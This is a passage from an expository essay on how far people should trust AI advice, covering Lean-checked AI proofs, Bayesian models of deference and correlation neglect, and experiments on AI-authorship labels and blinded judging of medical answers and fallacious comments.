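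For the manuscripts without code, readers had only weak checks, so the source strongly influenced what they thought and did. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes several of them. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish and would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. He therefore seems to have read them because of their source, despite their style. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the manuscripts without Lean verification, and wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model had failed to solve, which readers would need to judge how often it succeeds.

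Alex Townsend of Cornell thought that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, given how sceptical many mathematicians are of AI. This fits the arithmetic of the two advisers, since a strong check should leave a sceptic and an enthusiast almost equally confident even if they start with very different odds.

A strong check can settle a question even when nobody can follow the argument. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for a person to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in it the next day. By contrast, 12 human referees spent four years on a 1998 proof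 about the densest way to stack spheres and concluded that they were 99% sure of it, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*.

The check would be much less useful if Lean tended to miss the same errors as the AI model that wrote the proof. Hindustan Times gives two reasons to think it doesn't. Lean's checker applies fixed rules of logic, whereas an AI model works statistically. Programmers have written versions of the checker in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Rejecting the Riemann proof because an AI system helped write it would be a clear case of the genetic fallacy.

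Lean only checks the statement written in its language, which may differ from the claim that readers care about. Xena illustrates this with a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but the code also allows zero, which makes its statement false. Lean would reject any proof of that statement, but it accepts the statement itself as valid code. Among 290 of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves a lesser result, Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

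OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, had a similar mismatch. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution. The paper and the code may be two different proofs, in which case Lean has verified only the one in the code.

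Xataka lists four questions that Buzzard recommends asking about any claim that Lean has verified a proof. Does the code state the right theorem? Does it run? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean? For the Riemann proof, the answers to the first three are yes, and there is no sign that it exploits a bug.

### What a reader can learn from the source

Everyday advice can rarely be checked the way Lean checks a proof, so knowing its source remains useful. Besides the adviser's track record, a reader can learn from the source what kinds of error to expect, whose interests shaped the advice, and whether the adviser used the same evidence as the reader.

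The two-adviser example assumed that a weak check catches A's errors as easily as B's. Suppose instead that A is a fluent chatbot whose wrong answers pass the check 90% of the time, while B makes clumsy mistakes that pass only 10% of the time. Right answers from both still pass 95% of the time. An answer from A that passes is about 90% likely to be right, hardly better than before the check, while one from B is 93% likely to be right. B is still less accurate overall, but its answer is now safer to accept because its mistakes are easier to see. In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange points out that AI systems don't show the hesitation or self-doubt that can warn people about a human expert's answer. Readers should therefore give less weight to a confident tone and look for errors that fluent writing would hide.

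An adviser's interests matter because they can lead it to give the same advice whether or not that advice is right. Suppose a chain of garages runs a chatbot that recommends an immediate visit to 95% of drivers who need one and 80% of those who don't. This recommendation has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, so it should barely change a driver's mind. The chatbot tells the remaining drivers that they can wait. They make up 20% of those who don't need an immediate visit but only 5% of those who do, so this advice has a likelihood ratio of 4. Advice that goes against the company's interests can therefore be good evidence even when the chatbot's usual advice is not.

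A company's interests can also affect how it describes a sound result. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of particle physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. It described the result as part of a Millennium Prize problem, which carries a $1 million reward. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a polemical blog post on the website of Columbia University's mathematics department, argues that this claim was extremely misleading. Under the official problem statement, the kind of existence OpenAI proved does not count unless the solver also proves further properties. The post does not dispute the proof itself. OpenAI's commercial interests were a good reason to compare the press release with the theorem, but not to doubt the logic that Lean had checked.

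### Advice that repeats what a person already knows

Suppose the driver reads a forum post saying that amber lights can usually wait, then asks a chatbot, which finds the same post and gives the same answer. The driver may feel that two sources have confirmed the answer, but both rely on the same post. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this error can be. A disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. If one of them flags a patient and the other's conclusion is unknown, the chance of disease is just 6.5%, because the disease is so rare. If both flag the patient and they relied on independent evidence, the chance is 83.1%. But if the AI system read the same X-ray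 as the doctor and reached its answer in the same way, the second flag adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who neglected the correlation would wrongly put it at 83.1%.

Amin and colleagues build a more general model in which the effect of advice has two parts:

improvement from advice = value of the new information − cost of distortion in its use

The value of the new information is how much a perfectly rational person would gain by combining the advice with what they already know. Such a person can ignore useless advice, so advice never makes their decisions worse on average. The loss from distortion is how much worse a real person does by combining the advice with their own knowledge badly. The net effect of advice is the value of the new information minus the loss from distortion, so a real person does worse with advice than without it when the loss is larger. This equation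 holds for several standard ways of scoring errors, including the squared error of a numerical estimate.

To study correlation neglect, Amin and colleagues imagine that the person and the AI each draw on a set of equally informative clues and average them. The overlap between them is:

overlap = number of the AI's clues that the person already has ÷ total number of the AI's clues

For example, suppose a person has ten clues and the AI has five, four of which the person also has, so the overlap is 0.8. If general background knowledge is worth as much as another ten clues, the model's formulas give the errors below, scaled so that someone with only the background knowledge has an average squared error of 1.

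| Who makes the estimate | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.667 |
| Person alone | 0.500 |
| Person with advice, used perfectly | 0.493 |
| Person with advice, treated as independent | 0.528 |

The new information lowers the person's error by 0.007, but treating the AI's five clues as if they were all new raises it by 0.035, so the person would do better without the advice. The new information helps so little partly because the AI gives only its overall estimate, which mixes one new clue with four the person already had. If the AI gave the new clue separately, the person's error would fall to 0.476. A driver can apply this by asking a chatbot which facts led to its answer and looking for any they didn't already know.

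In the model, advice helps even a person who completely ignores the correlation, provided they already have less than half of the AI's clues. If they have more than half, a weak AI makes their estimates worse, and only a sufficiently strong one improves them. If AI systems keep improving and people do not learn to use them better, the AI alone eventually becomes more accurate than the person who takes its advice. This never happens to a perfectly rational person in the model, who always has something to add.

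Amin and colleagues also argue that overlap depends mainly on the subject, because a better model drawing on the same sources finds new and familiar clues in about the same proportions as before. Overlap would change if the AI gained access to new kinds of information, such as live readings from the car's sensors.

The model is theoretical, and its creators leave measuring overlap in real settings to future work. It also covers only one kind of distortion. In the experiments on judge-advisor decisions, many participants gave advice too little weight, which might partly cancel out double-counting when the overlap is high but would waste good information when it is low. The same weight can therefore be too high for one adviser and too low for another that is equally accurate, so accuracy alone is not enough to decide how much to rely on a source.

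### Replacing one's own judgment or adding to it

Philosophers have debated a similar question about human experts. Preemption is the view that an authority's judgment should replace a person's own reasons. Its main support is the track-record argument, which Lange attributes to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. The argument is that if an authority is right more often than a person is, mixing that person's own opinion into the authority's verdict will tend to make them less accurate. The total evidence view is that a person should add the authority's judgment to their other reasons and give it a lot of weight.

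The two views often lead to the same decision. Suppose a driver is right about yes/no questions 60% of the time, the chatbot is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. By Bayes' rule, the chatbot has a 93% chance of being right when they agree and an 86% chance when they disagree. The driver should follow the chatbot either way, but on the total evidence view should be a little less confident when they disagree.

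The views lead to different conclusions when the person knows something important that the authority doesn't. Perhaps the driver can also hear a grinding noise and forgot to mention it. If such a noise is 20 times as likely in a car that can't wait as in one that can, the chance that the chatbot's answer is right falls from 90% to 31%. Under preemption, the driver should still follow the answer.

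Lange considers this a standard objection to preemption and thinks AI makes the problem worse. People may assume that a system with an impressive record has already considered everything they know, especially when they can't see how it reached its answer. Preemption can also trap people in a community that trusts the wrong authorities, and software that selects what its users read could make this harder to notice. A doctor who drops their own reasoning for an unexplained AI diagnosis gives up one basis for belief without getting another that they understand.

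Lange therefore defends a version of the total evidence view for AI systems that have proved more reliable than their users. A person should defer to such a system unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question is outside the area in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
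- The person has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The grinding noise meets the last condition. The driver could weigh it against the chatbot's answer or, as Lange suggests for such cases, tell the chatbot about it and ask again. Lange adds that watching for these conditions would help human experts keep their skills and would give them a reason to oversee AI systems even if accuracy were the only goal.

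The total evidence view is right in principle, since ignoring relevant information can't improve the decisions of someone who weighs it correctly. But people often weigh it badly. The participants in Berger and colleagues' reanalysis, for example, rejected most of the correct advice that contradicted them. Such people could use the last of Lange's conditions to justify nearly every rejection, and many would do better to follow a reliable adviser every time. The condition is useful only if a person can name a specific fact that the system lacked. A feeling that the answer is wrong isn't enough. With that restriction, Lange's rule is close to preemption in ordinary cases and departs from it where preemption is most dangerous.

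People don't seem to follow either view closely. Landes and colleagues gave participants AI advice on everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to go out of one's way to pick up litter. In one study, seeing a chatbot give good or poor advice did not affect how persuasive participants found its later recommendations. In another, good reasons made a recommendation no more persuasive than no reasons, though absurd reasons may have made it less so. Participants seem to have accepted whatever looked good enough at the time, giving little weight to the chatbot's track record or the strength of its argument. Moral questions are a special case, because there are no agreed answers from which to calculate a track record. Many philosophers also object to deferring even to a wise adviser on moral questions, since people who defer may not develop their own moral judgment.

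### Can an AI system be an expert?

*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) rejects the idea that people could have a duty to rely on an AI system because of its superior expertise. It argues that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, however accurate their predictions. A person who uses such a system skilfully can form a "hybrid" agent with it, and this hybrid can be an expert and an authority.

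Lange is more willing to call some AI systems authorities. For Lange, authority depends on whether a system is in a better position than its user to reach the truth. Lange thinks AI systems already seem to play this role, and takes that as a reason to reject definitions that require an authority to have beliefs.

Whether AI systems can be experts matters less for calibrated trust than it may appear. A thermometer understands nothing about fever, but its reading is still good evidence of a patient's temperature. Under Bayes' rule, advice is evidence as long as a system is more likely to give it when it is right than when it is wrong. So even if AI systems can't be experts, people shouldn't necessarily ignore their advice. A lack of understanding might affect how a system behaves on unfamiliar questions, where its past record is a poor guide and a human expert could still reason from general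 principles. A definition of expertise can't settle how well a particular system handles such questions, so that has to be tested.

Few of the AI systems available in 2025 qualified as authorities, even on Lange's more generous account. A system would need sustained accuracy in its field, regular checks on its reliability and some way for users to notice when they should stop deferring. Lange thought that narrow medical imaging systems came close if they had undergone rigorous clinical validation and let doctors question odd results. A general chatbot might be just as accurate about amber engine lights, but a driver would have no grounds to defer to it as an authority until someone had measured its accuracy on that subject.

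## How do judgments change when the source is hidden?

Knowing that advice came from an AI system can be useful evidence, but it can also change how people see qualities they could judge from the text alone. The label effect is the change in how people judge identical content when its stated source changes. Suppose a driver finds a paragraph about an amber engine light clear and helpful when it carries a mechanic's name, but vague when it carries a chatbot's. The difference must come from the name, because the wording is the same.

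Many experiments have found that people like a text less when they think AI wrote it, but others have found no effect. Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up the comparison.

### Three ways to measure the label effect

In a disclosure experiment, everyone reads the same texts, some written by people and some by AI, but only one group learns who wrote what. Researchers don't have to deceive anyone, and the result shows what would happen if a real service started naming its sources. But when readers choose between a human text and an AI text, disclosure adds a label to both. If fewer readers then choose the AI text, the labels may have lowered their opinion of the AI text or raised their opinion of the human one.

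In a relabelling experiment, researchers give everyone the same text but tell some readers that a person wrote it and others that AI did. Only the label can then explain a difference in the readers' judgments. Adding a group that sees no label helps show which label had the effect. But researchers must mislead some participants, who may not believe them, and the experiment can't show whether AI writes better or worse than people do.

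In a swapped-label experiment, people choose between a human text and an AI text. One group sees no labels, another sees the true ones, and another sees them the wrong way round. This separates the effect of the labels from the quality of the texts. If the labels pull equally hard in both directions, then:

share choosing the AI text under true labels = blind share − label effect

share choosing the AI text under swapped labels = blind share + label effect

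The label effect is therefore half the gap between the two labelled groups, and the midpoint between them should match the blind group. The design still can't separate a liking for human work from a dislike of AI work, because the two labels always appear together.

### Ethical advice from a columnist and a chatbot

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared advice from GPT-4, a 2023 model, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes "The Ethicist" column in the *New York Times*. They used 20 dilemmas from the column, including one from a man who had hidden a trust fund from his spouse for years. The column printed all of them after GPT-4's release, so the model couldn't have learned Appiah's answers. Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, describe showing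 GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies and adjusting its instructions until its answers resembled his in length and layout. Otherwise, the style might have revealed the source.

In the main experiment, 642 people each considered five dilemmas. One group read only the dilemmas and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. The other two groups read both the expert's and the AI's answers and chose the more useful one. One of these groups was told the true source of each answer, and the other was not.

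| What participants saw | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| Both answers, sources named | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Both answers, sources hidden | 46.3% | 53.7% |

The human's share fell by 26.3 percentage points, of which 19.4 came from seeing the answers and 6.9 from hiding who wrote them. Showing sceptical colleagues an AI adviser's work may therefore do more to get it a fair hearing than hiding its identity.

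The larger figure is also less certain, because people who saw only the dilemma said whom they would prefer to ask, while the others said which answer was more useful. A person might want to discuss their marriage with a human and still think the chatbot wrote the better reply. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the change of question may explain part of the drop, and they treat only the comparison between named and hidden sources as a clean test of the label's effect. Their abstract also describes the final 46.3% as remaining "algorithm aversion", which is misleading because those participants didn't know which answer came from the AI and can only have preferred what Appiah wrote.

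In four of the 20 dilemmas, people chose the AI less often after reading its advice. One was about moving unattended beach gear, and another was about paying to enter a historical site with Confederate links. Appiah told the reader what to do in these cases, while GPT-4's advice was abstract. People were evidently responding to the content as well as the source.

In an earlier pilot that also hid the sources, participants chose GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. Members of the public chose it 59.6% of the time, an expert panel of academics and clergy 55.5%, and business students 51.3%, though only the public's preference was statistically reliable on its own. The blinding was imperfect because most of the students and experts, judging by their comments, realised by the end that the study involved AI. Participants still reported that they couldn't tell which answers it had written.

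### What happens when the labels are swapped

The French writer Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) retells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 of them. They then asked 556 people and 13 AI models which of two passages better matched a given style, such as Cockney or science fiction.

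In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) tested more practical writing. Online workers compared human texts with texts by GPT-4o, Claude 2 and a small version of Llama 3.1, three AI models available in August 2024. They judged which introduction to a Wikipedia article was more readable, which news summary was clearer and more relevant, and which paragraph was better argued. The table shows how often people or AI models chose the AI text in each experiment. The last two columns are calculated with the formulas above.

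| Judges and task | Blind | True labels | Swapped labels | Midpoint of labelled groups | Label effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, literary style | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 54.7% | 6.9 |
| AI models, literary style | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 47.0% | 17.2 |
| People, rephrasing | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 51.8% | 16.6 |
| People, summaries | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 57.9% | 18.7 |
| People, persuasion | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 52.4% | 16.1 |

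The midpoints are all within three points of the blind results, which suggests that the labels shifted judgments about equally in both directions. In every row, the AI text did worst when labeled correctly and best when labeled falsely. Zhu and colleagues describe a preference of over 30% for the human label, but this is a relative figure. In the rephrasing task, for example, the human text's share rose from 48.8% to 64.8%, or 16 percentage points, which is a relative increase of about a third.

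The workers in that study could hardly have identified the source by reading closely. When they had to guess which text a human had written, they were wrong about half the time for rephrasing and persuasion and 43% of the time for summaries. Guessing also weakened the blind test, because it made them think about authorship before they chose. By contrast, Haverals and Martin never mentioned AI to their blind group.

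The AI models showed much more bias than people did on the same passages. In a follow-up, 14 models judged one another's texts, and the gap between swapped and true labels was still 25.8 points. Anyone who grades writing with AI models therefore has as much reason to hide the source from the models as from people.

An experiment with ordinary questions found a similar pattern. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content -- Until They Know It's AI*, Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025) showed people answers by humans or AI and told half the participants which was which. People generally preferred the AI answers, but much less so when they knew the source. The questions ranged from politics to programming and came from sites such as Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, according to the university research group's own summary, HSE's *How Do People Perceive AI-Generated Content?* The researchers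 call this a field experiment, but the participants came from Prolific, which recruits people for paid studies, and they had not asked the questions and didn't need the answers.

### Attempts to remove the penalty

*Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, March 2023) reported that an AI label made no meaningful difference to how people rated short stories, but lowered their ratings of emotional first-person poems. This suggested that people mainly object to AI when the work seems distinctly human, but further experiments did not support this. By June 2024, the team had run 16 experiments with 27,491 participants and found that disclosing AI involvement lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

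Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, describes the team's attempts to eliminate this penalty. They varied the point of view and emotional tone, compared poems with prose, and replaced human characters with animals, aliens and robots. They asked some readers to judge a text as art and others to judge its logic and coherence. Some participants first read about AI's impressive abilities, and others met an AI with a name and a gender. None of this reliably reduced the penalty. Even when a person had supposedly used AI as a tool, readers judged the story as harshly as if AI had written it alone.

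That last result matters for people who disclose that they use AI at work. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) reports a similar penalty for disclosing AI help with argumentative essays and creative stories, especially when AI had generated some of the content. Disclosure also often made readers disagree more about the same piece of writing. The average effect can therefore be small even when some readers care a lot about AI involvement, because others don't mind it.

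The penalty can apply to advice too. In an experiment reported in *Me vs. the machine?*, everyone read the same advice from ChatGPT, but some believed another online worker had written it. Those who knew the real source rated the advice as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic, and were less inclined to recommend following it.

### Experiments that found little or no penalty

In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had 254 people read one of two very short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model. Some saw the name of a human author, some saw Claude's, and some saw no author. On a seven-point scale, average ratings were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no author named. The differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

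This result conflicts less with Raj and colleagues' finding than it seems to. A 6.2% penalty would be about 0.3 points here, and the observed gap between the human and AI labels was 0.2. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts the AI label's effect between a penalty of about 0.6 points and a bonus of about 0.2. As Todasco and Cesare say, the experiment was too small to distinguish a typical penalty from none.

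A small sample is a less likely explanation for the result on political messages. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave Americans AI-written arguments about policies such as paying college athletes. The arguments changed people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Labelling them as written by an AI or a human made no significant difference to this shift, to how accurate people thought the arguments were, or to whether they would share them, even though 94.6% of those who saw a label believed it. The experiment took place in 2024 and had 1,601 participants, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*. The researchers deliberately chose less polarising issues, on which people were open to persuasion, and corrected errors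 in the texts.

In mid-2024, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed a news article about universal basic income to a random sample of 3,861 British adults (*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, 2025). For half of them, the article ended with a label saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on general worry about misinformation.

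Disclosure even seemed to help in one small study of consultants. In *GPT in the Loop*, Yang, Allen and colleagues had two students prepare research briefs for client pitches and then revise them with ChatGPT 3.5. In June 2023, 27 managers at a consulting firm rated both versions. The 16 who knew which version was revised with ChatGPT wanted to use about 13 percentage points more of the content than the 11 who didn't. This held for both versions, so the managers weren't simply favoring the AI-revised one. They may have valued openness, or the two groups, which were tiny and sat in separate classrooms, may have differed for some other reason.

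Other experiments have measured behavior. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) found that advice encouraging dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from a person or an AI. According to Rotterdam School of Management, people who knew their advice came from AI behaved no differently from people who didn't.

### Why the results differ

One explanation is that a label changes what people think of a text more than what they think or do about its subject. The British experiment supports this most directly, because the same readers doubted the article's accuracy a little more but supported the policy just as much. The advice experiments in *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* found what the title states. There are exceptions. Gallegos and colleagues found no drop even in perceived accuracy. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*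 (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive under an AI label, especially when the alternative was a human expert.

The effect of a source label probably also depends on whether people choose between texts or rate them. Someone choosing between two nearly equal texts may let a slight preference for human work decide, and many such choices add up to a large swing. In the ethics experiment, hiding the source changed the average rating of each answer by less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but it reversed which answer most people chose. The large swings that Zhu and colleagues found may therefore reflect a preference no stronger than the one behind the 6.2% penalty in ratings of single texts.

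The evidence that wording matters is weaker. Gallegos and colleagues called their AI an "expert" trained in US policy, which may have protected it from the penalty. But Raj and colleagues also told people how capable AI was, and the penalty remained. Haverals and Martin worried that "AI-generated, written by GPT-4" sounded less distinguished than Queneau's name, so they tried neutral labels and even "an award-winning AI". The bias stayed about the same, but only AI models served as judges in these checks, so we don't know how people would have reacted.

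Background knowledge may make more difference than the label's exact words. In the British experiment, the drop in perceived accuracy was 0.16 points smaller among people who had first read a short introduction to generative AI. Wang and colleagues suggest that the introduction made AI seem more normal. Attitudes to AI also mattered in Todasco and Cesare's experiment, where people who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story with an AI label than one with a human label, while those who liked AI showed no such gap. Landrum and colleagues (2026) found that people who are sceptical of medical authority may view AI health advice more favourably. Two experiments could therefore produce different averages because they recruited different people.

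Labels strongly affect beliefs about effort. Todasco and Cesare's participants thought the story had taken a typical human author 148 minutes and Claude six. People who thought a story had taken longer also enjoyed it more, even among those who knew that Claude had written it, but they may have assumed that a story they enjoyed took a long time to write. If believing that a story took little effort were enough to spoil it, such a large difference should have produced a clear penalty. When the consulting managers knew that briefs had been made with ChatGPT, they also thought the briefs had taken less time, but they still wanted to use more of them. Raj and colleagues found that perceived authenticity explained the penalty in their study better than effort did.

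It is also unclear whether people dislike AI or favour humans. In the ethics experiment, hiding the sources raised the AI's average rating from 4.90 to 5.05 and lowered Appiah's from 5.18 to 4.94. The AI's gain was too small to be statistically reliable by itself, so Appiah may have lost more from anonymity than the AI gained. But Appiah is a well-known expert, and a stranger's name might have raised ratings less. The British result suggests dislike of AI, since an AI label lowered perceived accuracy compared with no label.

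But leaving off the label isn't neutral, because readers still guess who or what wrote the text. The British article looked like a BBC web page, which would lead many readers to assume that a journalist wrote it. Readers thought Todasco and Cesare's unlabelled stories had taken 75 minutes to write, about half the estimate for a human author but about 12 times the estimate for Claude. The consulting managers who received no information suspected ChatGPT in 77% of the briefs, including those written without it. As AI writing becomes more common, more readers may suspect it, and removing the label would then give AI work less protection from their doubts.

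### Preferences without a right answer

A label effect is not always a mistake. Readers can see for themselves whether a paragraph is readable, so the author's identity should not affect that judgment. But they usually can't tell whether a news report is accurate, and AI models in 2024 sometimes invented facts, so trusting an AI article slightly less was not obviously unreasonable. Someone who enjoys a poem partly because they think a person lived through the events in it is also not mistaken to enjoy it less after learning that nobody did.

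The main question about advice is whether people judge it more accurately when its source is hidden. These experiments can't answer that, because they measured liking, perceived quality or persuasion without any ground truth. The people who rated the ethical advice did not face the dilemmas themselves, and nobody checked how the advice would have worked out. Meincke and colleagues concede that participants judged its substance and its writing together. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Appiah attributed the AI's success to its persuasiveness and its ability to find a "cultural average", neither of which makes advice right. If the same test used the amber engine light, readers who didn't know the source might well choose a fluent AI answer that ruins the engine over a clumsy one that saves it, and the experiment would record only that they preferred the AI.

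## Can blinded judges tell good advice from bad?

A few experiments have compared blinded judges' assessments with a separate measure of quality. They suggest that people who don't know the source can recognise poor advice when the fault is visible in the text, but often miss it when finding the fault requires outside knowledge.

### Medical answers from doctors and an AI

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where physicians answer patients. They had GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT, answer the same questions. Four physicians then graded each AI answer as accurate (3 points), maybe accurate (2) or not accurate (1). The 56% of answers whose grades totaled at least 10 out of 12 counted as high accuracy, and the other 44% as low.

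An answer could count as "low accuracy" even if no physician had called it inaccurate. A "maybe" meant that the information was debatable or depended on the patient's situation, and an answer with one yes and three maybes fell into that group.

The researchers picked 30 answers by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. Each of the three experiments had about 100 online participants, who each read ten questions with one answer apiece. In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and they were right about half the time for each kind of answer. They rated their confidence at nearly 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

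In the second experiment, participants judged the answers without any label. The table gives the results from the study's 2024 preprint. Every row except the first uses a five-point scale.

| Blind judgment | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
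| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers at least as highly as the doctors' answers and were about as willing to follow them. They scored the high-accuracy answers slightly above the low-accuracy ones, but none of those differences was statistically reliable. If calling an answer valid counts as accepting it, the first row gives a d′ of about 0.5 and an acceptance threshold of about −1.4. Discrimination was therefore about as weak as in Berger and colleagues' reanalysis, and participants were ready to accept nearly every answer.

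One question shows why this was hard. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A reader who knew no medicine would see nothing in GPT-3's answer to suggest it was bad advice.

The blinding was also imperfect. For the questions about following the advice, participants were told to imagine asking their doctor, which may have led some to think of every answer as a doctor's.

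In the third experiment, the researchers told participants, at random, that all the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. The label usually made little difference, though high-accuracy AI answers scored 4.55 for trustworthiness under the doctor label and 4.10 under the other two. Participants were equally willing to follow low-accuracy answers whether they thought AI or a doctor had written them (3.69 in both cases).

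### How far to trust the physicians' grades

The physicians who graded the AI answers knew an AI had written them. To see whether this mattered, Shekar and colleagues had three of these physicians grade the doctors' answers too, and recruited six other physicians to grade both kinds without knowing the source. Each answer received three grades, for a maximum total of 9.

The blinded physicians gave the AI answers an average of 8.11 for accuracy and the doctors' answers 8.24, which was not a reliable difference. Physicians who knew the source gave them 7.00 and 8.12. Both groups scored the doctors' answers about equally, so the second group can't simply have been stricter overall.

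This weakens the study's main conclusion. With four graders, an average of 7.00 out of 9 would be about 9.3 out of 12, just below the cut-off for high accuracy, and 8.11 would be 10.8. Blind grading would probably have moved many answers out of the low group. Blinded physicians may not have seen the difference either, so lay people can hardly be blamed for missing it.

But the physicians who knew the source may have read the AI answers more suspiciously and found real errors that the others missed. We can't tell from the study whether they were prejudiced or usefully suspicious, because its only standard of accuracy was physicians' opinions.

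GPT-3 is also far weaker than current models. Shekar and colleagues expect their findings to hold for newer models because these still sometimes invent information. Better models make fewer errors, but lay readers have no more medical knowledge to help them notice those that remain.

### Faulty reasoning under five labels

Errors of logic are easier to study because a reader can find them without outside knowledge. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) recruited 505 Americans in January 2026 to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles. Half the comments contained a fallacy. One of the fallacious comments was that people in Nepal should keep fearing snakes because the fear had saved lives for so long.

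People wrote all the comments with AI assistance, but participants received one of four statements about who wrote them, or no statement. The table shows average ratings on a five-point scale.

| Stated author | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
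| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

The gap, which measures how well people told good reasoning from bad, was largest when they saw no label. Naming a human author reduced it by about 70%, entirely because people became more lenient towards fallacies. The two groups that believed a human was the main author also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they read less critically. They were just as confident in their ratings as the other labelled groups.

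The AI label, by contrast, did not work as a warning. Fallacious comments scored 2.53 with it and 2.40 without any label, a difference that was not statistically reliable. This is odd, since people reading unlabelled comments on a news site would normally assume that other people wrote them. Explicitly stating that a human wrote the comments may have worked as an endorsement.

The medical study showed no such harm from naming a human. If anything, the gap in trust between high-accuracy and low-accuracy AI answers was wider under the doctor label (0.46 points) than under the AI label (0.17 points). With only about 33 people per label, this difference could easily be chance.

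Nahar and colleagues' blinded judges had several advantages over Shekar and colleagues'. They had read a short introduction to fallacies, they knew their task was to assess logic, and the comments contained all the information they needed. Half of the comments were also fallacious, probably a far higher share than people meet in ordinary reading. The judges' success therefore shows that blinded people can find a particular kind of visible error when they are looking for it.

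Three AI models from 2025 rated the same comments. Unlike the models that judged literary style for Haverals and Martin, they hardly reacted to the labels. With no label, people distinguished sound comments from fallacious ones more sharply than any model did. The gap was 1.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.80 for GPT-5.2 and 0.74 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### What survives when the label is gone

Blinding hides who wrote an answer, but readers can still see whether it is fluent, detailed and confident, and whether it agrees with them. If these qualities make wrong advice convincing, blinding can't prevent over-reliance.

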